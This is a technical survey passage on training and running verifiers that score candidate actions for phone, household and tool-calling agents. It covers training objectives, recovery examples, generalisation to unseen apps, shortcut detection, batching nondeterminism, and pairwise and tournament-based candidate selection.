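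The drawback of training on pairs is that the level of the scores is arbitrary. Scores of 102.0 and 101.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.5, so the verifier never learns to tell a step with one good candidate from a step where all of them are bad. If a builder wants the agent to stop and ask for help when scores fall below a minimum, they have to set that minimum from labelled steps, and it may not work equally well on every screen. Dai and colleagues didn't compare their verifier with one trained on single actions, so the case for pairs rests more on reasoning than on an experiment.

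The VeGAS verifier learns to write text. Its target is o3's explanation followed by the verdict. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | input, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the explanation and verdict. The verdict is a single word after one or more sentences of explanation, so most of the loss concerns how well the verifier reproduces o3's wording. That teaches it what to check, but it could also learn to write a convincing explanation and still reach the wrong verdict.

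Li and colleagues tried three objectives with the same small model, Qwen3-4B. In each case the prompt contains the history h, descriptions of the tools m, and two actions in random order, and the model answers 1 or 2.

- The label-only version learns the answer y directly, with L = −log p(y | h, a₁, a₂, m).
- The version with reasoning learns to write an explanation r from GPT-5-mini before the answer, with L = −log p(r, y | h, a₁, a₂, m).
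- The reinforcement learning version writes its own reasoning. It gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average reward.

The third version uses GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and three of eight are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer is 0.625 above it and each wrong one is 0.375 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Unlike imitation, GRPO doesn't penalise a model for reasoning differently from its teacher.

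### What improved the results

V-Droid's score on AndroidWorld rose from 15.0% to 59.5% and was still rising at the end, when the last doubling of the data added 12.1 points. The extra pairs may not account for all of that gain. The later data covered more apps, and the final verifier trained for longer than usual and learned from examples of recovering from a mistake. The recovery examples alone added 7.3 points, or about eight tasks. If the previous round's verifier had no such examples, doubling the ordinary data added only 4.8 points.

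To make a recovery example, Dai and colleagues started from a correct step, had the agent take a wrong action, and labelled the action that undoes it as right. The agent usually undoes a wrong tap by going back, and wrong text by clearing the box. In one run, V-Droid had to find a file's properties in an app not in its training data. It tapped the file, went back, then pressed and held the file's name to get the properties. Such detours lengthened the average run from 10.3 to 11.6 steps.

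With too many recovery examples, the agent went back again and again, probably because wrong screens far outnumber right ones. If each of 49 wrong actions leads to its own wrong screen, "go back" or another undoing action would be right on 98% of the screens in an unfiltered set, and a verifier could do well by always giving it the highest score. Dai and colleagues therefore limited recovery pairs to about 2.5% of the data. *OS-Oracle* favors going back more strongly in its labels, treating every other action on a mistaken screen as wrong, even though some of those screens may offer a direct way forward. A builder who uses either method should track how often the agent goes back.

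In the household tasks, the source of the explanations mattered less. VeGAS scored 69% on LangR with the cheaper Qwen teacher and 71% with the more expensive teacher. That difference is about 16 tasks and could be partly chance, so a builder can reasonably start with the cheaper model.

The training objective made a large difference in ToolPRMBench. All three trained versions were trained on BFCL and ToolSandbox, then tested on held-out instructions from those two and on GTA and ToolTalk, which were not used in training. The table shows accuracy in percent.

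| Training | BFCL | ToolSandbox | GTA (new) | ToolTalk (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 37.8 | 63.5 | 66.2 |
| Label only | 47.7 | 77.7 | 38.1 | 65.1 |
| Reasoning and label | 57.7 | 83.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 73.3 |

Li and colleagues report relative drops of 20.4% and 13.6% outside the training benchmarks for the two versions trained by imitation, and a gain of 21.8% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. These figures match a comparison with the untrained model, although the text reads as if they describe changes in accuracy between familiar and new benchmarks. On GTA and ToolTalk together, the untrained model averaged 64.9%, the label-only imitation version 51.6%, the imitation version with reasoning 56.0% and the reinforcement learning version 79.0%. Both imitation versions were therefore less accurate on new tools than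 the model they started from, and the label-only version fell well below guessing on GTA.

On ToolSandbox, however, reinforcement learning had the lowest accuracy of the three trained versions. The experiment also covers only one small model and four benchmarks, and the BFCL column is again weak evidence. The results are still a good reason to try reinforcement learning when the agent will encounter new tools, and to include the untrained model in every test.

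### New apps, new policies and shortcuts

A fine-tuned verifier often scores actions in apps that were not in its training data, and it may not have learned what their buttons do. Dai and colleagues suggest this is why V-Droid tapped a file when it should have pressed and held it. The risk is greatest when the training tasks are artificial. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that verifiers trained only on coding benchmarks had an AUROC of 0.45–0.48 on real users' work, no better than chance at separating good work from bad.

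A drop in task success alone doesn't identify this problem, because the policy may also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. With Qian and colleagues' verifier and GPT-4 as the policy, success fell from 88.0% on familiar household tasks to 62.7% in new scenes and 72.2% on new tasks, but the new tasks took about twice as many steps, so they were harder for the policy too. To test the verifier itself, a builder can keep several whole apps out of the training data, then measure coverage and how often the verifier's top choice is right, both in those apps and in familiar ones. The split has to be by app because steps from the same app look alike, and a verifier can do well on them by memorizing the screens.

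The policy can change too. Hsieh and colleagues' verifier depends on its policy by definition, because its score estimates the chance of success if that policy continues. GAIA's results suggest that a verifier can also depend on the policies that supplied the wrong actions in its training data. The table gives the percentage of single steps on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, at which the agent's action matched the recording. With the first-round verifier, the agent chose among eight candidates.

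| Policy | Alone | With the verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.0 (7B) | 58.2 | 67.5 | 9.3 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 55.8 | 64.5 | 8.7 |
| UI-TARS 1.5, closed version | 62.4 | 64.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 60.6 | 63.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 17.0 | 3.8 |

The wrong actions in the training data came from UI-TARS 1.0 and 1.5, and the 7B versions of these agents gained the most. Qwen2.5-VL started at about the same level as UI-TARS 1.0 but gained less than a third as much. Other differences may contribute. For example, GPT-4o rarely clicked in the right place, so the verifier had few correct candidates to choose from. Wang, Fu and colleagues also trained a second verifier on actions the first one had chosen, to catch mistakes the first one missed. This changed the results by between −0.4 and +1.8 points, so most of the benefit came from the first round.

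The VeGAS verifier improved three larger policies it had never trained with, perhaps because it learned from wrong actions that o3 invented, which were not specific to one policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that verifiers trained only to predict success could become too specific to one coding model, while those also trained on the 24 behaviours worked across models. When the policy changes, the builder should repeat the test on logged decisions with the new policy's proposals, and add the new mistakes to the training data if the false-yes rate has risen.

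A verifier trained on invented errors can also learn to recognise the style in which they were written. If o3 describes mistakes more hesitantly than correct actions, the verifier can learn to detect hesitation. Singhi and colleagues tried to prevent this by forbidding phrases such as "mistakenly doing X" in the invented runs. Yet one of their published examples of the finished system contains reasoning in which the robot "(mistakenly)" sees a second lettuce in the fridge. The verifier rejected the action and gave a different reason, but the word may have contributed to the rejection. Such wording might also help explain why the text-only verifier did as well on LangR as the one that received images.

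Rules for generating errors can be similarly narrow. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) trains a phone agent to notice when an action has failed, using examples of failures that leave the screen unchanged. The paper acknowledges that these examples leave out crashes and taps that open the wrong page. An agent trained this way could learn to treat any change on the screen as success. Li and colleagues also found that adding invented errors to the training data raised accuracy on GTA by more than 22% in relative terms but made almost no difference on ToolTalk, so invented errors that help in one environment may not help in another.

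One test for shortcuts is to remove the user's instruction from the prompt. Whether picking up an apple is right depends on what the user asked for, so without the instruction, a verifier should do little better than 50% on a balanced set of such actions. If it scores 80%, something else in the text reveals the labels. A builder can also rewrite the policy's reasoning in neutral words, without changing the action, and count how many verdicts change. Finally, the builder should test the verifier on real mistakes from the agent's logs as well as invented ones. If it catches 90% of the invented mistakes but only 50% of the real ones, more invented data of the same kind is unlikely to help.

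## Scoring many candidates at once

People use "batch scoring" for three practices. In parallel scoring, each candidate has its own prompt, and the computer processes the prompts together. In joint scoring, one prompt contains several candidates, and the model judges all of them in a single answer. In pairwise comparison, each prompt contains two candidates, and the agent combines many such comparisons into a ranking. Parallel scoring saves time without changing what the model reads about each candidate. In joint scoring and pairwise comparison, the model sees candidates together, which can make its judgments better or worse.

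### Separate prompts, processed together

A language model processes its prompt many tokens at a time but writes its answer one token at a time, so writing is usually the slow part. V-Droid's score depends only on the first word of the answer, so its verifier writes almost nothing. In tests by Dai and colleagues, V-Droid took an average of 0.74 seconds to score about 50 actions and choose one. UI-TARS-7B, a phone agent of similar size, took 0.97 seconds to write a single action without reasoning and 10.6 seconds with it.

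V-Droid also relies on prefix caching. The intermediate results a model computes for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when several prompts begin with the same text, the model can compute the results for that text once and reuse them. Suppose each prompt begins with 2,000 tokens giving the goal, history and screen, and ends with a 20-token question about one action. Scoring 50 actions means processing 50 × 2,020 = 101,000 tokens without caching, but only 2,000 + 50 × 20 = 3,000 with it.

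V-Droid's prompt puts the candidate last to get this saving. V-Droid scores one action first to fill the cache, then scores the others in groups of the same type, such as clicks or scrolls, because questions about the same type of action share a few more words.

The table shows the average time per decision on three types of graphics processor (GPU).

| GPU | One GPU, no caching | One GPU, caching | Several GPUs, caching |
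|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7.1 s | 1.4 s | 0.72 s (four) |
| RTX 4090 | 7.8 s | 1.0 s | 0.74 s (two) |
| A6000 | 11.4 s | 1.6 s | 0.81 s (four) |

Prefix caching sped up decisions about five- to eightfold on a single GPU. Dai and colleagues credit it with a tenfold speed-up, but that figure includes the effect of adding GPUs.

Scoring takes 0.44 of the 0.74 seconds on two RTX 4090s, and filling in typed text takes an average of 0.30. A whole step takes 4.3 seconds, mostly because GPT-4 takes three seconds to summarise the last action. Scoring is about a tenth of the total, so making it faster would hardly speed up the agent. Dai and colleagues also estimate from the processing speed of a phone's own chip that a decision would take about 2.5 seconds there, but they did not run the verifier on a phone.

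VeGAS has more writing to do, because its policy and its verifier both reason before they answer. Singhi and colleagues measured how long one step takes when the calls run in parallel:

| Candidates | Verdicts per candidate | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 3 s |
| 4 | 5 | 24 | 5 s |
| 8 | 5 | 48 | 6 s |
| 16 | 5 | 96 | 8 s |

The time grows slowly because a GPU can generate many answers at once. Some delay is unavoidable, since the verifier can't score an action until the policy has proposed it. The extra five seconds for 16 candidates add up to 100 seconds over a 20-step task. Each call also uses computing power, so 96 calls use far more of it than one, which matters to anyone who shares GPUs with other users or pays for each token.

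### When the batch changes a score

In parallel scoring, the model scores each candidate without access to the others. A candidate's score should therefore be the same whatever else is in the batch, but rounding can change it slightly.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, it gets 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

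In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a GPU gives exactly the same result every time it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. But the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch has a different size or shape, and because of rounding, a different order can change the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a request's result can depend on which other requests share its batch. On a busy server, those requests change from moment to moment.

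Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They ran the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and measured the gap between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens at 32,640 positions. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. For a verifier whose two most likely tokens are "yes" and "no", this gap is the size of the log-odds.

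| Number format | Typical shift in the gap | 99.9% of shifts were at most | Changes in the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

Running the text alone twice gave the same results, so the differences came from batching. In another FP16 test, the most likely token changed at 62 positions, and the gap had been below 0.05 at all of them.

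Batching can therefore flip a verdict only if "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, but it can flip an agent's choice whenever two candidates have nearly equal scores, however high or low those scores are. In the invented file-sharing example, the probabilities of "yes" without reasoning were 0.74 for pressing and holding the file name and 0.71 for tapping it. The log-odds are 1.05 and 0.90, a difference of 0.15. If each shifted independently by a typical 0.084, the difference would typically shift by about 0.12, so batching could occasionally reverse the choice. With probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, the difference would be 0.98, too large for even two shifts of 0.375 in opposite directions to reverse.

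These figures come from one small model, and other systems can be noisier. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports shifts of 0.2 to 0.5 for identical prompts, which are larger than the typical shift here. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that batch size hardly mattered once a batch held more than one prompt. The effect of batching varied oddly with prompt length. With 512-token prompts, batching changed nothing at any batch size they tried. With 384-token prompts, a batch of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 shifted more than half the gaps. A builder who tests prompts of only one length could wrongly conclude that batching has no effect.

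Shuffling the candidates within a batch usually shouldn't change their scores. *LLM-42* (2026) describes GPU routines that give an item the same result wherever it is in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. But V-Droid's groups probably vary in size, because a screen may have 20 things to click and two to scroll. The scores for a click and a scroll on the same screen could therefore be computed with slightly different rounding.

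Written reasoning can turn a tiny difference into a large one, because a single changed word can lead to a different argument. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most likely token. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. For a general model of the same size, the BF16 figure was 1.7 points. The set has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points equals fewer than three problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of hardware. VeGAS samples its reasoning at random, which probably hides most of this effect.

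Reversing a near tie seldom matters much for accuracy, because the verifier's scores for the two candidates barely differed. It matters more for debugging, since a builder who reruns a failed task may see the agent take a different action. FP32 removes almost all of the variation but takes roughly twice the memory and computing time. *MarginGate* (2026) uses less by rechecking only the steps where the top two tokens are close. With Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking 18.6% of the steps made the output fully repeatable. An agent could similarly rescore its top two candidates at a fixed batch size when their scores are close.

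Training can also make near ties rarer. Dai and colleagues trained V-Droid's final verifier for 20 passes through the data, more than usual for their method, because longer training widened the gap between the scores of right and wrong actions.

### Several items in one prompt

Joint scoring processes the history only once, but prefix caching gives parallel scoring most of the same saving. Joint scoring therefore uses much less compute only if caching isn't available, or if the verifier would otherwise write separate reasoning about every candidate.

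A better reason to put candidates in one prompt is that the model can compare them. Tapping a file name may look like a sensible way to start sharing the file when it is judged alone, but it may look worse next to "press and hold the file name", which is a cue that a long press opens a menu. *RLPO* (2026), a paper on ranking customer reviews, points out that scoring items one by one misses such relations within a list. Its example is redundancy among the top results, which matters little to an agent that performs only one action.

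Joint scoring can also reduce accuracy. Using a fifth of RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues had six models check each output against either one criterion or several per call. On coding runs, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions.

Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of evidence the model has to find. A coding run is long, and the facts needed to judge one criterion may be scattered over many commands, edits and repairs. A model that checks five criteria at once has to find five such sets of facts. Peng and colleagues also cite BatchEval, a 2024 method for judging several texts in one prompt, for the concern that such prompts divide a model's attention.

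The RuVerBench experiment batched criteria for one output, not candidate actions. A coding run can meet all five criteria, but an agent must choose one action, so the comparison between items matters more. Candidate actions also share most of their evidence (the goal, the history and the screen), which could make joint scoring easier. However, a phone agent may have 50 actions to judge, ten times as many items as in the largest of these batches. Peng and colleagues' results are a good reason to test joint scoring before using it with long histories, but they aren't enough to predict how much accuracy an agent would lose.

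Dai and colleagues trained a selector that read the whole list of actions, which is closer to an agent's task. It did worse than scoring each action separately, but it had far fewer training examples. To isolate the effect of the list, a researcher would have to give the same candidates, both as a list and one at a time, to a single model that had not been trained for either format.

The order of the candidates can also bias their scores. If a model tends to favour items near the top of a list, an agent that always lists screen elements from top to bottom will make the same kind of mistake on every screen. If the agent always puts a default action such as "declare the task complete" last, and the model gives less weight to the end of the list, the agent will tend to carry on after it has finished. Shuffling the list before each call makes this error random instead of constant, and averaging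 the scores over several shuffles reduces it, but each shuffle needs another call.

Scores given to a list of candidates together are also hard to compare between steps. A mediocre action may get 8 out of 10 in a list of bad ones and 5 in a list of good ones. This doesn't affect the choice within a list, but it makes a rule such as "ask for help if the best score is below 7" less reliable. An agent could choose an action from the list and then score it in a separate prompt to decide whether to perform it.

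### Comparing candidates in pairs

Comparing two candidates also gives the model a contrast while keeping the prompt short. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier findings that pairwise judgments agree with human judgments better than separate scores do. Pairwise judgments are also more easily swayed by length and tone, while separate scoring is more vulnerable to answers written to deceive the judge.

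Kwok and colleagues compared the two approaches on finished solutions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on a set of software problems and two mathematics competitions.

| How the system chose | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Separate scores | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| V1, an earlier pairwise method | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

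Both pairwise methods did better than scoring each solution separately, but they used more calls. For N solutions, separate scoring had a budget of N calls, V1 had 3N and LLM-as-a-Verifier had 2N. Separate scoring might have narrowed the gap if it had judged each solution two or three times. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 problems, V1's lead over separate scoring was only about four problems.

Pairwise comparison suffers from position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever candidate comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose a model's log-odds of preferring the first candidate are d + b, where d is how much higher the model rates that candidate, ignoring order, and b is a constant bonus for being first. Let the model rate pressing and holding 0.4 higher than tapping, and let b be 1.0. If pressing and holding comes first, the log-odds of preferring it are 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, a probability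 of 0.80. If it comes second, they are 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, a probability of 0.35.

With only one order, position would decide the result. Averaging the log-odds from both orders gives (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4, which is the model's preference without the position effect. If the model returns only a choice, it picks whichever candidate is listed first both times, and the agent should treat the pair as a tie. Swapping doubles the number of calls. It also can't fully correct a bias that differs in size between the two orders, for example if a long action gains more from being first than a short one does.

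Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 190 for 20 candidates and 1,225 for 50. A program can't safely sort the candidates with fewer comparisons, because a model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Kwok and colleagues reduce the number with a method they call the probabilistic pivot tournament. The model rates both candidates in a pair, and the method rescales the ratings to a range from 0 to 1. It then converts the ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ into a probability that candidate i is better:

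P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)).

Ratings of 0.9 and 0.7 give a probability of 0.55. Even 1 against 0 gives only 0.73, so no single comparison can settle the tournament. With 20 candidates and three pivots, it works like this:

1. The program arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each one with the next, which takes 20 comparisons. Every candidate comes first in one prompt and second in another, so a constant position bias cancels out on average.
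2. It averages each candidate's two win probabilities. The three candidates with the highest averages become the pivots.
3. It compares each of the other 17 candidates with each pivot, which takes 17 × 3 = 51 comparisons, and compares the pivots with one another, which takes 3.
4. It averages each candidate's win probabilities over all of its comparisons and chooses the candidate with the highest average.

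The total is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, against 190 for a full round-robin. The published procedure skips pairs already compared in the ring. That removes four to six comparisons, depending on whether any pivots were neighbours, and leaves 68 to 70.

To see how much accuracy this sacrifices, Kwok and colleagues collected 20 finished runs for each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks.

| Method | Comparisons in total | Tasks completed |
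|---|---|---|
| One run, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
| Tournament with 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Tournament with 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Tournament with 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

The totals fit about 69 tasks, not 89. Perhaps the researchers skipped tasks where all 20 runs succeeded or all failed, since choosing among those runs couldn't change the result. With three pivots, the tournament needed 36% of the full round-robin's comparisons and completed about one task fewer. A single pivot gave most of the improvement.

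The tournament has a weakness that a full round-robin avoids. Pivots are compared with every candidate, including the weakest, while the others are compared mostly with pivots. Dividing by the number of comparisons doesn't correct for this. Suppose the best candidate rates 1.0, three others rate 0.9 and the remaining 16 rate 0.3. If the best candidate is between two of the 0.9s in the ring, it wins those comparisons only narrowly and doesn't become a pivot. Its final average is 0.525, from three narrow wins over the pivots. Each pivot averages about 0.62 because of its easy wins over the weak candidates, so the tournament chooses a pivot. A builder can reduce this risk by using more pivots, or by comparing the winner with any candidate that beat all the pivots.

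Position bias can also return after the ring, because the published procedure lists the ordinary candidate before the pivot in each later pair. If the code keeps that order in the prompt, a model that favours the first position will underrate the pivots. Randomising the order within each pair avoids this.

The tournament saves little when there are few candidates. With nine candidates and three pivots, it needs 24 to 26 comparisons, while a full round-robin needs 36. With four candidates, the round-robin needs only six. Tournament comparisons can run in parallel, but comparisons with the pivots can't start until the ring is complete, so the agent waits for at least two rounds of calls.

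For an agent with 50 possible actions, scoring each one separately and then comparing only the top three in pairs would take far fewer calls than comparing every pair. Comparing three pairs in both orders adds six calls. The model then directly compares the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and the separate scores can still be used to decide whether any action is good enough. This method misses the right action if the separate scores rank it fourth or lower, so a builder should first check how often that happens on labelled steps.

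### Testing whether the batch changes the choice

A builder can measure all of these effects on the labelled steps from the earlier test of accuracy:

1. Choose 200 steps with short, medium and long histories, and keep the candidates fixed.
2. Score each candidate alone, one request at a time, and then do it again. Any step where the top action changes shows the verifier's ordinary variation.
3. Score the same prompts in parallel at the batch sizes the agent will use, and repeat with the candidates in shuffled order.
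4. Put all the candidates for a step into one prompt. Score them in the original order, in reverse and in several random orders.
5. Count the steps where the top action differs from the one chosen when scoring alone. Treat equivalent actions as the same, and use the labels to count how many changes corrected a mistake and how many introduced one.

Suppose scoring each candidate alone a second time changes the top action at one step, and parallel scoring changes it at three. If the top two scores were nearly tied at those steps, parallel scoring is safe to use. Suppose also that joint scoring changes the choice at 40 steps, correcting nine mistakes, introducing 25 new ones, and leaving the other six choices as right or wrong as before. A split of 25 to nine is too uneven to be chance, so joint scoring makes this verifier worse. If shuffling the candidates in the joint prompt also changes about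 40 choices, their order is probably a large part of the problem, and averaging over several orders may help.

Even if a format changes no choices in 200 steps, the true rate of changed choices could be as high as about 1.5%. That may be too high for actions the agent can't undo, so those need a larger sample of their own. If parallel scoring reverses choices between candidates whose scores were far apart, rounding is an unlikely cause. The builder should then look for a programming error, such as code that returns the scores in a different order from the candidates.
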